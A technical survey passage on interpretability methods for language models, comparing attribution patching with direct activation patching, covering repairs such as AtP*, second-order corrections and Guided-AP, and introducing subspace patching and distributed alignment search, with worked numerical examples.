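Nanda estimates how much computation attribution patching saves on GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and a residual stream of 1,600 numbers. Each head uses 64 of these numbers, so there are 25 heads per layer and 1,200 in the model. On a 100-token prompt, patching each head at each position takes 120,000 forward passes. Attribution patching takes two forward passes and one backward pass, which is equivalent to about four forward passes.

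120,000 / 4 = 30,000

Nanda acknowledges that this comparison is somewhat unfair, because a stepwise search avoids most of the 120,000 passes. Starting with whole heads and splitting ten of them by position takes 1,200 + 10 × 100 = 2,200 passes, which is 550 times as many as attribution patching.

Attribution patching saves more compute relative to a full sweep as the number of units grows. Four passes also give estimates for all 2.7 billion neuron-position pairs in Chinchilla, although storing both sets of activations and the gradients at two bytes per number would take about 16 GB. But for the 12 attention layers of GPT-2 small, a full sweep takes only three times as much compute as attribution patching.

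### Summing scores from the finest level upwards

The estimate for a group of parallel units is exactly the sum of their separate estimates. An attention layer's output is the sum of its heads' outputs, so the layer's estimate is the sum of the heads' estimates. Likewise, an MLP layer's estimate is the sum of its neurons' estimates, and a head's estimate over the whole prompt is the sum of its estimates at each position.

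This rule does not hold across layers. Suppose a head in layer 7 writes 0 in the corrupted run and 1 in the clean run. A head in layer 8 doubles that number and writes the result, and the metric is the sum of the two outputs. Patching the first head changes the metric by 3, because it also changes the second head's output. Patching the second head alone changes it by 2. This example is linear, so both estimates are exact, and they add up to 5. But patching both heads together changes the metric by only 3, since the first head's score already includes its effect through the second. For the same reason, the scores of a head's query, key and value need not add up to the score of the output computed from them.

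Because the estimates add within a layer, an analyst can start with the finest units. In GPT-2 small, one set of passes gives a score for each neuron at each position in a 15-token prompt, or 552,960 scores. Adding these over positions gives a score for each of the 36,864 neurons, and adding those within each layer gives 12 layer scores. The analyst can therefore see the estimates for a layer's parts before deciding whether to discard the layer.

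Effects of opposite sign still cancel in these sums. In the earlier example of two heads with effects of +2.0 and −1.9, the layer's score is only 0.1. Summing the absolute values instead gives 3.9, so the layer no longer looks unimportant. But this sum doesn't estimate the effect of patching the whole layer, and it favours units with many parts. If each of 3,072 neurons has a random effect of +0.001 or −0.001, the ordinary sum will typically have a magnitude of about 0.06, while the sum of absolute values will be 3.07. An analyst can avoid this bias by comparing only units with the same number of parts, or by using the largest absolute score within each unit.

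Effects can also cancel across prompt pairs, so Kramár and colleagues take the absolute value of each unit's estimate on each pair before averaging. They found that effects often cancelled across the 120 pairs in their version of the John and Mary task, but did not measure how much taking absolute values first improved the ranking.

### Why large units are harder to estimate

A linear approximation is accurate only for small changes in the activation. *When Attribution Patching Lies* derives the main error term, which grows with the square of the size of the change if its direction stays the same. Replacing one head's output usually changes the residual stream only slightly, but replacing the whole stream can change it a lot.

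Nanda compared estimates with direct patches in GPT-2 small on the John and Mary task. The estimates were good for attention layers, for every MLP layer except the first, and for the outputs, queries, keys, values and attention patterns of heads. They were poor for the first MLP layer and the residual stream, although the residual-stream map still roughly showed where the information moved.

Layer normalisation causes part of the problem. Before a layer reads the residual stream, the model rescales the stream's vector v to a standard length. Apart from other details of this step, the layer receives v / |v|. Making v longer doesn't change this result, so the gradient estimate omits any part of a patch that points along v. It omits little of a small patch, because two unrelated vectors with hundreds of entries are nearly perpendicular.

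Patching the whole stream replaces v with a vector of similar length that may point in quite a different direction. Suppose both vectors have length 1, with an angle θ between them. The stream's component along the corrupted vector then falls from 1 to cos θ, but the gradient estimate leaves out this change of 1 − cos θ, which is 0.015 at 10° and 0.5 at 60°.

After the last layer, only this rescaling and a linear step remain before the logits. Ignoring any fixed bias, the two results are

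true effect = m_clean − m_corrupted

estimate = m_clean − m_corrupted × cos θ

With the earlier values of 3.337 and −3.202, and an angle of 60°, the true effect is 6.54 but the estimate is 4.94. Nanda had expected the estimates to be almost exact for patches to the residual stream near the end of the model, and was surprised that layer normalisation made them unreliable.

One remedy is to treat |v| as a constant during the backward pass. In the example above, this gives the exact answer. But if a patch only makes v longer, the true effect is zero, which the ordinary gradient estimates correctly and the modified one does not. In a model consisting only of this rescaling step, Kramár and colleagues found that holding the length constant nearly always helped when the angle was more than 60°, but often increased the error at smaller angles. They expected the change to help with residual streams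 but left testing this to later work.

*RelP* (Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) modifies the backward pass to hold the length constant and change how gradients pass through attention and MLP layers. The paper compares this method with ordinary attribution patching on the residual stream, attention outputs and MLP outputs of eight models, using 100 John and Mary pairs. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with direct patching was 0.006 for ordinary attribution patching and 0.956 for the modified version, which uses the same number of passes.

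A few extreme values can ruin a correlation, so the first figure does not necessarily mean that every MLP layer had a bad estimate. The experiment also doesn't isolate the contribution of layer normalisation. Still, the result is a strong reason not to rank whole MLP layers by the ordinary gradient. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses the modified backward pass to score components when searching for circuits.

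### Finding the most important units in Pythia

In 2024, Kramár and colleagues compared attribution patching with direct patching in random order and with three other methods, Blocks, Hierarchical and Subsampling. They used four Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. One set of units contained the query, key, value and output of every attention head, and the other contained every MLP neuron. In both sets, they treated each token position separately. They patched corrupted activations into the clean run and used the negative log probability of the correct token as the metric.

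| Task | Units | Prompt pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Name the country of a city | Neurons | 1 |
| Name the recipient of a drink | Attention units | 1 |
| Continue a random piece of text | Both sets | 1 |
| Name the recipient, using six names | Attention units | 120 |
| Choose between "a" and "an" | Neurons | 100 |

They counted the passes each method needed to find and verify the K units with the largest true effects, including the passes for the initial scores and one pass for each unit tested. Units were tested in order of score until all K had been found. A perfect ranking would take K passes. Suppose attribution patching places the ten most important units among its first 25. Finding all ten then takes 4 + 25 = 29 passes. If it places one of them at rank 5,000 instead, the total rises to 5,004.

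This measure heavily penalises false negatives, which are units with large true effects that receive low scores. False positives matter much less, because verification reveals each one in a single pass. To summarise the results, Kramár and colleagues divided the number of passes each method needed by the number a perfect ranking would need, then averaged this ratio over many values of K, with more weight on small ones.

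Attribution patching did significantly better overall than the other methods. It was only somewhat less effective on the random text, where the two prompts had nothing in common, so its success didn't depend on closely matched prompts. It also did well on the two tasks with many pairs. There it was compared only with Subsampling and an improved form of direct patching, because the number of passes Blocks and Hierarchical need grows with the number of pairs.

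Even a corrected version of the method missed a small minority of units. The search was much less sensitive to these errors when the target was 90% of the top K units instead of all of them.

These results are strong evidence for using gradients to rank heads and neurons, at least in models similar to Pythia. They don't show that the scores have the right size, because the test depends only on their order. Kramár and colleagues also didn't test whole layers or windows of layers.

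The direction of patching may matter too. On the task with 120 pairs, the corrected version was notably worse at predicting the effects of patching clean activations into the corrupted run, and the researchers had no satisfactory explanation. Nanda got good results in that direction with GPT-2 small. Because the results are mixed, an analyst should check a sample of scores before relying on them.

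### Estimating connections

To score a connection between two units, the analyst multiplies the change in the first unit's output by the gradient at the second unit's input. A unit's input is the sum of all earlier outputs, so every connection into that input has the same gradient. The same two forward passes and one backward pass therefore provide the values needed to score all 32,491 connections in GPT-2 small.

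Combining these values takes a dot product for each connection at each position. Kramár and colleagues calculate that in Pythia-2.8B, these dot products take more compute than obtaining the values, even when each MLP layer is a single unit. Scoring would take far more compute if each neuron were a separate unit.

In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) compared this method with ACDC, which patches connections one at a time. They averaged the absolute scores over prompt pairs and kept the highest-ranked connections. They checked the results against circuits that researchers had found by hand for three tasks: John and Mary, Greater-Than, and completing the documentation of a Python function.

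The methods were scored at each possible cutoff by the share of the known circuit they found and the share of other connections they wrongly included. Attribution patching did best on two tasks and ACDC did best on the third. This early result is useful, but these hand-made circuits were incomplete, so a connection counted as an error might matter.

The scores were much less accurate as estimates of individual effects. On the Python task, which used a small attention-only model, Syed and colleagues found that the estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the true effects (R² = 0.27). The line of best fit had a slope of 0.531, which they took to mean that attribution patching makes effects look about twice as large as they are.

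That interpretation may be too simple. The slope of an ordinary least-squares line equals the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the two spreads. An R² of 0.27 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.52, so the two sets of scores would have nearly the same spread. The low slope could then come mostly from scattered errors, which halving every score would not fix. But some of the largest errors were overestimates, particularly for connections from the token encodings.

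Attribution patching can recover much of a circuit despite this weak match, because recovery mainly requires separating important connections from the many that have almost no effect. On the John and Mary task, only six connections outside the known circuit had estimates above 0.25 or below −0.25.

Syed and colleagues got better results on the Python task by running attribution patching first and then ACDC on the remaining connections. If they kept the top 1,000 connections in GPT-2 small, for example, ACDC would test about 3% of the original number.

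Attribution patching also needs a metric whose gradient is not zero when nothing is patched. The ACDC paper recommends KL divergence, which measures how far the patched model's predictions differ from the original ones. Without a patch, KL divergence is at its minimum of zero, so its gradient is also zero and attribution patching would score every connection as zero. The logit difference avoids this problem because a patch can move it in either direction.

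### Choosing between estimates and direct patches

An analyst with N units and D prompt pairs can compare the costs directly. If K units go on to verification,

patching everything = N × D

estimating and verifying = (4 + K) × D

Estimation therefore saves compute only if N is greater than K + 4. The estimate's accuracy also depends on the kind of unit, which leads to the following rule.

| Units and prompts | Suggested method |
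|---|---|
| Layers, windows or residual streams; few units | Patch every unit |
| The same units at each position of a long prompt | Blocks for one pair, Subsampling for many |
| Heads at all positions; small model and few pairs | Patch every unit |
| Heads at single positions, neurons or connections | Estimate, then verify |

The first two rows follow the advice of Kramár and colleagues. They recommend the ordinary estimate for neurons when averaging over many pairs, and a correction for queries and keys, because attention patterns can make the ordinary gradient misleading. In the third row, estimating would save little, since a full sweep over GPT-2 small's 144 heads takes only seconds on one pair. The full sweep also can't miss a head because of a bad gradient.

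How much to check depends on how many missed units the analyst can tolerate. Verifying a short list is enough to find a few components worth studying. An analyst who wants to claim that no other unit matters should verify more units, then patch random subsets of the rest to put an upper limit on any effect the estimate missed. When neither missed units nor false positives matter much, the analyst can skip verification.

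Suppose we want to find important neurons at single positions in GPT-2 small, using 100 pairs of 15-token prompts. Patching all 552,960 units directly would take 55.3 million passes, or about 64 days at the earlier 0.1 seconds per pass. Estimating all the patches takes the equivalent of 4 × 100 = 400 passes. Verifying the top 200 units on every pair takes another 20,000, for a total of 20,400 passes, or 34 minutes.

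Nearly all of that time goes to verification. Testing the 200 neurons on 10 pairs first, then only the best 50 on the other 90, reduces verification to 2,000 + 4,500 = 6,500 passes. The whole search then takes 6,900 passes, or about 12 minutes, but the first round may eliminate a neuron that matters on only a few pairs.

If missing neurons would be a serious problem, we can keep the full verification and add 10,000 passes, patching a random 1% of the remaining units on a randomly chosen pair in each. This raises the total to 30,400 passes, which take 51 minutes. Patching every neuron would take about 1,800 times as many passes.

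## When the gradient estimate is wrong, and how to repair it

Verification exposes units whose effects the gradient overestimates, but a unit with a falsely low score may never be verified. Kramár and colleagues found two common causes of these false negatives. In saturated attention, the gradient is close to zero even though a large change would have a large effect. In near-cancellation, a unit's direct effect on the output and its indirect effect through later layers almost offset each other, so a small error in estimating either one can give the unit a falsely low score. They developed a repair for each and called the combined method AtP*.

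### Saturated attention

A head uses a softmax to turn its query–key scores into attention weights. When only one key changes, the weight p on its position follows an S-shaped curve:

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here x is the position's score minus the combined score of the others. The slope of the curve is p(1 − p), which is close to zero when the weight p is near 0 or 1.

Suppose x is 6 in the clean run, which gives a weight of 0.998, and patching in the corrupted key lowers x to −2. The weight falls to 0.119, a change of −0.878. But the slope at x = 6 is 0.0025, so the gradient estimate of the change is −8 × 0.0025 = −0.020, about 45 times too small.

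The gradient can also overestimate. If x starts at 0 and rises to 8, the weight rises by 0.5, but the gradient predicts a rise of 2.

Kramár and colleagues compared estimates with direct patches in Pythia-12B, on a prompt about a city and its country, and found many pronounced false negatives among the queries and keys. Many of these units also caused large changes in attention weights, which fits this explanation.

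Their repair recomputes the softmax with the patched query or key and uses the gradient only for what follows:

estimate = sum over weights of (patched weight − original weight) × gradient of the metric with respect to that weight

In the example, the change in the weight is now exactly −0.878. The estimate of how that change affects later layers may still be wrong.

For queries, the analyst combines the corrupted run's queries with the clean run's keys, which takes about as much compute as the model's normal attention calculation. Keys are harder because each one affects the weights of every later query. Recomputing all the weights for each key would take work that grows with the cube of the prompt length. Kramár and colleagues reduce this to the square by rescaling the other weights, which keep their proportions. If the patched position's weight changes from p to p′, every other weight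 is multiplied by (1 − p′) / (1 − p). Correcting all the queries and keys takes less compute than two forward passes per prompt pair.

### Direct and indirect effects that nearly cancel

A head's output can affect the logits directly and change what later layers do. Suppose a head's direct effect is +1.00 and its indirect effect is −0.90, for a true total of 0.10. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is 1.00 − 0.99 = 0.01, ten times too small. Unlike two opposing heads hidden in one layer's score, this head has a clear total effect that patching it would measure correctly.

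The repair, called GradDrop, blocks the gradient through one layer, computes all the estimates again, and repeats this for each of the model's L layers. It then combines the absolute values:

score = (sum over layers of |estimate with that layer blocked|) / (L − 1)

The divisor is L − 1 because blocking the unit's own layer always gives an estimate of zero. Suppose the model in the example has 12 layers and the whole indirect effect passes through one later layer. Blocking that layer gives an estimate of 1.00, blocking the head's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other ten gives 0.01. The score is (1.00 + 10 × 0.01) / 11 = 0.10. This matches the true effect exactly only by coincidence, since the method is designed to move hidden units up the ranking, not to measure their effects.

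GradDrop takes L extra backward passes for a model with L layers, or (L + 1) / 2 if the analyst reuses intermediate results. For GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, this is equivalent to about 24 forward passes, or about 13 with reuse. With both repairs, attribution patching takes the equivalent of about 30 forward passes per prompt pair. Directly patching the queries, keys, values and outputs at every position of a 15-token prompt takes 8,640.

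Kramár and colleagues looked for cancellation in the three largest neuron false negatives that GradDrop had corrected. In two of them, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect, so the indirect effect must have offset most of it. The third had no direct effect. Its error may have come from cancellation between indirect paths, which GradDrop can also disrupt.

For attention units on the city prompt, most of the improvement came from recomputing the softmax. GradDrop also helps less when averaging over many prompt pairs, because near-cancellation tends to depend on the particular prompt. Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend both repairs for a single pair, but only the softmax recomputation for a larger set.

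### A bound on the largest missed effect

Neither repair guarantees that the search finds every important unit. To check for missed units, Kramár and colleagues set aside the highest-scoring units (1,024 in their tests) and apply Subsampling to the rest. Subsampling compares the average effect of random subsets that include a given unit with the average effect of those that don't.

They then choose a threshold θ and test whether the data rule out an effect at least that large:

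t = (θ − |difference between the two averages|) / standard error

A large t is evidence that the unit's effect is below θ. The upper bound is the smallest θ that the test can rule out for every remaining unit at the chosen confidence level.

Suppose we run 10,000 passes and patch a random 1% of GPT-2 small's 36,864 neurons in each, so that each neuron is patched about 100 times. If the subsets' effects have a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard error of each neuron's estimated effect is about 0.1 / √100 = 0.01. Even if no neuron has any effect, the largest of the 36,864 estimates will be about 0.042 by chance. Ruling out a true effect at 99% confidence adds another 0.023, so the bound is about 0.065. Reducing the bound tenfold would take 100 times as many passes.

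The test assumes that the averages are unbiased and roughly normal. Interactions between units can bias the averages, so the stated confidence level is only approximate. In one experiment by Kramár and colleagues, the procedure found the largest missed unit fairly early. In another, there was no large missed unit, and the bound kept falling as they added samples. The procedure saves the most computation when there are many prompt pairs, because each pass can use a different pair, while verifying 1,024 units takes 1,024 passes on every pair.

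### The second-order correction

*When Attribution Patching Lies* takes a more general approach by estimating the largest part of the error that the straight-line approximation leaves out. If δ is the change in a unit's activation, then

true effect = g · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

The first term is the ordinary estimate, where g is the gradient. H is the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives that describes how the gradient changes as the activation changes. Doubling δ doubles the first term, quadruples the second and can multiply the remainder by about eight. Large patches are therefore more likely to need the correction, but it is also less reliable for them.

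The Hessian for a vector with 768 entries has almost 590,000 entries, but the analyst doesn't need to compute them all. Differentiating g · δ gives the Hessian-vector product Hδ, and the dot product of Hδ with δ is the required number.

The paper also defines a reliability score:

reliability score = |½ δᵀHδ| / |g · δ|

A high score means the estimate is unreliable, despite the score's name. A score of 1 means the correction is as large as the estimate.

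If the patch is too large for one correction, the analyst can divide it into K equal steps and compute a new gradient and Hessian-vector product at each step. This reduces the bound on the remainder by a factor of K². The next table shows results for attention heads. The error is the average absolute error on the five heads with the largest true effects, divided by the range of true effects.

| Model and task | Ordinary estimate | One step | Five steps |
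|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, John and Mary | 18.07% | 12.00% | 2.97% |
| Pythia-410M, John and Mary | 22.34% | 47.48% | 18.03% |
| Llama 3.1-8B, John and Mary | 19.78% | 8.42% | 3.54% |
| GPT-2 small, Greater-Than | 44.06% | 33.80% | 23.33% |
| Gemma 2-2B, factual completion | 51.71% | 43.16% | 40.66% |
| Llama 3.1-8B, factual completion | 53.19% | 50.50% | 48.69% |

With one step, the error in Pythia-410M more than doubled. The researchers attribute this to activation changes too large for a single second-order approximation. Five steps brought the error below that of the ordinary estimate. On factual completion, large errors remained even with five steps.

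These gains are smaller in the paper's full table than in its text. According to the text, one step reduces the error on the top five heads by 72% to 90%. The table covers 14 combinations of model and task, and one step reduces the error by 4% to 62% in 12 of them and increases it in one. In the remaining case, Gemma 2-2B on Greater-Than, the error falls by 92%, but according to a note to the table, Gemma's tokeniser is incompatible with this task.

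The higher range matches an appendix table of median errors across all heads. In GPT-2 small, for example, the median falls from 5.1% to 1.3%. The text seems to give these figures for the wrong measure. This matters because analysts want to find the heads with the largest effects, and the correction improved the estimates for those heads less than for a typical head.

### Screening, flagging and fixing

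The paper proposes a three-step procedure called Screen–Flag–Fix:

1. Estimate every unit's effect with attribution patching.
2. Flag the units whose reliability score exceeds a threshold, such as 0.3.
3. Apply the second-order correction to the flagged units.

Head 4.11 in GPT-2 small shows how this can help. Across 50 John and Mary prompts, its true effect of 0.765 ranks 7th among the 144 heads. The ordinary estimate of 0.174 ranks 27th. The correction adds 0.230, raising the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. The head's reliability score is 0.230 / 0.174 = 1.32, well above the threshold.

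The score also flags many units that don't need correction. In a test of 3,600 cases in Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 89% of the cases with errors above 50%. But it flagged 40% of all cases, and only 36% of those had errors that large.

The numerator of the reliability score is the size of the correction, so an analyst who has calculated the score can already correct the estimate. The paper reports that correcting only flagged units on one task gave 97% of the benefit for 28% of the computation. That reduction is hard to reconcile with having to compute every unit's score first. The score would be more useful for choosing which units to patch directly or correct in several steps.

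For individual heads, a direct patch also takes less compute. It gives the exact effect in one forward pass, while by the paper's count one step takes two backward passes per head, equivalent to about four forward passes.

A single product could instead correct all the heads at once, as an appendix to the paper describes. But if every head's activation changes together, the result for head i is

½ × sum over j of δᵢᵀHᵢⱼδⱼ

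This includes the head's own curvature (the term where j = i) and its interactions with every other head. The shortcut therefore saves compute by estimating a different quantity from the one an ordinary sweep measures, since an ordinary sweep patches each head alone and includes no interactions between heads.

### Whether local repairs are enough

The researchers argue that repairs such as AtP* are incomplete because they address the nonlinearity next to the patched unit, while most of the error comes from the rest of the network. In three models, the curvature across the whole network was 2 to 66 times the local curvature, and the two were almost uncorrelated (0.04). Correcting the estimates for MLP neurons with local curvature alone gave errors above 750%.

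This is good evidence against using local curvature to correct the gradient estimates for neurons, but AtP* doesn't do that. It recomputes the softmax exactly for queries and keys, and its GradDrop step changes the gradient across whole layers.

The two papers also measured neurons at different points. Kramár and colleagues used the value after the activation function, the nonlinear function each neuron applies to its input, while *When Attribution Patching Lies* reports its main neuron results for the value before it. Patching either value has the same effect on the model, but in Pythia-410M the estimate's median error was 35.2% before the function and 4.3% after it. Using the value after the function therefore removes most of the error without extra passes. Second-order correction reduced the remaining error by only 7%.

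In a direct comparison on attention heads in Pythia-410M, AtP* reduced the error from 4.4% to 2.9%, while second-order correction reduced it to 1.0%. But the researchers measured head outputs, and the softmax repair in AtP* changes only the estimates for queries and keys. They also wrote their own version of AtP* and described GradDrop differently from the original. They listed their version as needing no more compute than ordinary attribution patching, although the original GradDrop needs a backward pass for each layer.

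The criteria also differ. Kramár and colleagues tested whether the estimates ranked units correctly, but not whether the size of each estimate was accurate. A repair can move a unit high enough in the ranking to be verified and still leave a large error in its estimated effect.

The earlier saturation example shows why a local repair can still be the best choice. The next table gives the estimated change in the attention weight when x falls from 6 to −2. Integrated gradients averages the gradient at several points between the two activations.

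| Method | Estimated change |
|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient | −0.020 |
| One second-order step | −0.098 |
| Five second-order steps | −0.920 |
| Integrated gradients, five points | −0.887 |
| Recomputed softmax | −0.878 (exact) |

The estimate from one second-order step is still about nine times too small. Recomputing the softmax handles the softmax exactly but does not correct for curvature in later layers. The evidence therefore supports recomputing the softmax for queries and keys, and using a correction that covers the rest of the network when the analyst needs accurate effects for head outputs.

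### Using a few exact patches to correct the rest

Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, use direct patches to learn about the errors in other estimates. Their method, Guided-AP, relies on the finding that many units' errors on the same prompt have the same sign. For the MLP neurons in one layer, it works as follows:

1. Estimate every neuron's effect with attribution patching.
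2. Sort the neurons by the absolute size of their estimates and divide them into eight equal groups.
3. Patch eight neurons from each group, or 64 in total, and find the median error of their estimates.
4. Patch the 192 neurons with the largest estimates among the rest.
5. Add the median error from step 3 to every estimate that has not been replaced by an exact measurement.

This takes 256 direct patches per layer. Zhang and colleagues tested three layers in each of three models. The table shows how much Guided-AP reduced the average absolute error compared with using the same running time to patch only the neurons with the largest estimates.

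| Model | Neurons per layer | John and Mary | Factual completion | Subject–verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2-9B | 14,336 | 17.4% | 26.2% | 19.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 17,408 | 24.0% | 12.3% | 10.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 25,600 | 17.3% | 17.5% | 13.7% |

The 17% to 26% reduction for Gemma needs no earlier prompts, so it has no break-even point, but the 64 neurons must be representative. When the researchers calculated the shift from the neurons with the largest estimates instead, the error increased in eight of the nine combinations of model and task. It nearly doubled on the John and Mary task in Gemma.

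The corrected estimates are more accurate for many small effects, but they add little to a search for the most important neurons. In Gemma, both Guided-AP and simple verification found nearly all of the ten neurons with the largest effects.

A comparison on 30 prompts per task in Gemma also shows how much computation second-order corrections can require. Error here is the sum of absolute errors divided by the sum of absolute true effects.

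| Method | John and Mary | Factual completion | Subject–verb agreement | Seconds per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1.474% | 1.828% | 1.404% | 0.3 |
| Patching the largest estimates | 1.292% | 1.725% | 0.909% | 1.3–2.6 |
| AtP* and patching | 1.286% | 1.721% | 0.898% | 2.6–3.5 |
| Five second-order steps | 1.313% | 1.757% | 0.928% | 169–170 |
| Guided-AP | 0.952% | 1.230% | 0.723% | 1.3–2.7 |
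| Patching every neuron | 0 | 0 | 0 | 53–125 |

Correcting 256 neurons with five second-order steps took longer than patching all 14,336 neurons directly. Part of the difference may come from how well each method uses the GPU, but the result strongly favors direct patches when the units are individual neurons.

Sharing one Hessian-vector product among many units would take less time, but the result would again include the interactions between units. Zhang and colleagues compared each attention head's interactions with its own curvature in Qwen3-8B on John and Mary. The median ratio of interactions to curvature rose from 5.8 for a set of 32 heads to 77.2 for all 1,152.

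For analyses with many prompts, a different version of Guided-AP uses direct patches on earlier prompts to learn each attention head's typical error. Zhang and colleagues tested it on Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They spread 1,600 direct patches over 50 calibration prompts and evaluated it on another 100.

The learned errors can be used to correct the estimate of each head's average effect without directly patching the new prompts. On factual completion, this reduced the error by 75% to 79% compared with ordinary attribution patching, but for Qwen2.5-7B on John and Mary it increased the error by 52%. A correction improves an average only if it has the same sign as the true error and is less than twice its size. The calibration patches went to heads with large estimates on particular prompts, and the errors of those heads on those prompts may not have been typical.

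Another use of the learned errors is to choose which 16 to 128 heads to patch on each new prompt. The next table shows the projected number of prompts needed to offset the computation used for calibration in the settings where the method helped.

| Use | Break-even number of prompts |
|---|---|
| Correcting average effects | 527–2,744 |
| Choosing 16 heads to patch per prompt | 1,900–24,000 |

The range for choosing heads also covers a version that calibrates with random Hessian-vector products instead of direct patches. These figures are projected from measured running times, because the evaluation used only 100 prompts. At that size, patching the heads with the largest estimates was the better choice in every setting.

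### Integrated gradients, RelP and GIM

With S points between the original and patched activations, integrated gradients gives

estimate = δ · average gradient along the path

As S increases, the estimate for a single unit approaches its exact patching effect if only that unit moves along the path. This requires S forward and backward passes per unit. With S = 10, Llama 3.1-8B's 1,024 heads require 10,240 forward and backward passes per prompt. *When Attribution Patching Lies* estimates that this would take about 25 GPU-days for one task. Direct patching would give exact results with 1,024 forward passes per prompt, about one thirtieth of the compute. This form of integrated gradients is therefore useful mainly as a benchmark for other estimates.

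Moving all units along the path together takes only S forward and backward passes per prompt, however many units the model has. Researchers use this version to score connections when searching for circuits. Its scores include interactions between units, so they don't estimate the effect of patching each unit alone.

RelP and GIM take about as much compute as ordinary attribution patching, because they change the rules of the backward pass instead of adding more passes. RelP is a reasonable choice for ranking coarse units, because its results on whole MLP outputs are much better.

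GIM, a method by Edin and colleagues, changes how gradients pass through the softmax, mainly to find connections that together reproduce the model's behaviour. *When Attribution Patching Lies* tested it on 13 combinations of model and task, and on 12 of them its error on the top five heads was larger than that of ordinary attribution patching. On the John and Mary task in GPT-2 small, GIM's error was 54.71%, compared with 18.07% for ordinary attribution patching. The paper notes that this doesn't show that GIM fails at finding circuits, because estimating the effects of individual heads accurately and finding a faithful set of connections are different goals.

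| Method | Compute beyond attribution patching, per prompt pair | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Recomputed softmax | Less than 2 forward passes | Queries and keys |
| GradDrop | Up to one backward pass per layer | Near-cancellation on a single pair |
| Guided-AP, one prompt | 256 direct patches per layer in the tests | Accurate sizes for many small effects |
| RelP | None | Coarse units, especially MLP outputs |
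| GIM | None | Circuits of connections |
| Integrated gradients, all units together | About S forward and backward passes | Circuits of connections |
| Integrated gradients, one unit at a time | S forward and backward passes per unit | Benchmarking other estimates |

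## From whole activations to subspaces

In every search so far, the analyst chooses from a list of units and can patch each one or estimate its effect. No such list exists for subspaces, because a model can store information along any direction that mixes many entries of a vector. The analyst has to either train a procedure to find a useful direction or choose one from a dictionary, which is a list of directions computed in advance.

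### Patching part of a vector

A direction is a vector v of length 1, and the dot product a · v measures how much of an activation a lies along it. A subspace patch replaces only that amount:

patched = a_corrupted + [(a_clean − a_corrupted) · v] v

For a subspace spanned by several perpendicular directions, the analyst adds one such term per direction. If v has a single entry of 1 and zeros elsewhere, the formula patches one neuron. If the subspace has as many directions as the activation vector has entries, the formula patches the whole vector.

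Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give a small example. A network takes two inputs, each 1 for true or 0 for false, and outputs "true" only if both are true:

neuron 1 = 0.94 × first input − 0.34 × second input

neuron 2 = 0.34 × first input + 0.94 × second input

output = neuron 1 + neuron 2 − 1.8, where a positive result means "true"

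Each neuron mixes both inputs, but the first input acts only along the direction v = (0.94, 0.34). Suppose the corrupted input is (false, true), with activation (−0.34, 0.94), and the clean input is (true, false), with activation (0.94, 0.34). We want to copy only the first input's clean value into the corrupted run, which should make the network behave as if it had received (true, true).

The activations differ by (1.28, −0.60), and the dot product of this difference with v is 1.28 × 0.94 − 0.60 × 0.34 ≈ 1.0. Adding 1.0 × (0.94, 0.34) to the corrupted activation gives (0.60, 1.28). The output is 0.08, so the network's answer is "true". The next table compares this patch with others and adds a second clean input. The right answer is "true" in both columns.

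| Part copied into (false, true) | Clean input (true, false) | Clean input (true, true) |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 0.08, true | −0.26, false |
| Neuron 2 | −1.80, false | −0.86, false |
| Both neurons | −0.52, false | 0.08, true |
| Direction v | 0.08, true | 0.08, true |

Only patching the direction gives the right answer both times. In the first column, the patched run should give an answer that neither input gives alone, which is why papers on subspaces usually call the inputs "source" and "base" instead of "clean" and "corrupted".

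### Distributed alignment search

In the example, we could calculate v from the network's weights. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced, learns v by gradient descent. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes DAS as activation patching in a transformed basis, meaning a new set of axes for the same activation vector.

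DAS starts from a hypothesis about the algorithm a model uses and its causal variables, the intermediate quantities that determine the answer. In one experiment, a network received four objects and judged whether the first pair and the second pair had the same relation, meaning that both pairs matched or both differed. It should answer "true" for A, A, B, B and for A, B, C, D, but "false" for A, B, C, C. A natural algorithm for this task has two causal variables: whether the first two objects match, and whether the last two do.

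1. Take a clean and a corrupted input. Use the algorithm to work out the answer for the corrupted input if the variable had its value from the clean one.
2. Choose a layer, a token position and a number of directions, k.
3. Start with a random rotation matrix, which defines new perpendicular axes for the activation, and patch along the first k axes.
4. Compare the network's answer with the algorithm's, and adjust the rotation to make the algorithm's answer more likely. Leave the network's own weights unchanged.
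5. Repeat over many pairs of inputs.

The training loss is the cross-entropy, which for a single correct answer is

loss = sum over pairs of −log(probability of the algorithm's answer in the patched run)

The usual score is interchange accuracy, the share of pairs on which the patched network gives the algorithm's answer.

Geiger and colleagues tested both matching variables together in a network with 16 neurons per layer. In the first layer, DAS reached an accuracy of 1.00, compared with 0.60 for an exhaustive search over groups of neighbouring neurons and 0.73 for the neurons closest to the learned subspaces. These scores come from the training data, so they don't show how well the alignment transfers to new inputs. In the third layer, DAS scored 0.50, no better than chance.

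A learned subspace can still be too coarse. Geiger and colleagues trained a second rotation inside the first to look for a simpler variable. In the network above, the subspace for "the first two objects match" contained no usable record of the first object (0.51). In BERT, a small language model, they found a subspace that seemed to represent whether one word implies another, as "dog" implies "mammal". But a part of it that represented only a word's identity scored 0.97, so they concluded that the subspace stored the two words rather than the relation between them.

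### Counting the training runs

DAS learns the directions, but the analyst has to choose everything else by trial. For one causal variable,

training runs = layers × positions × subspace sizes

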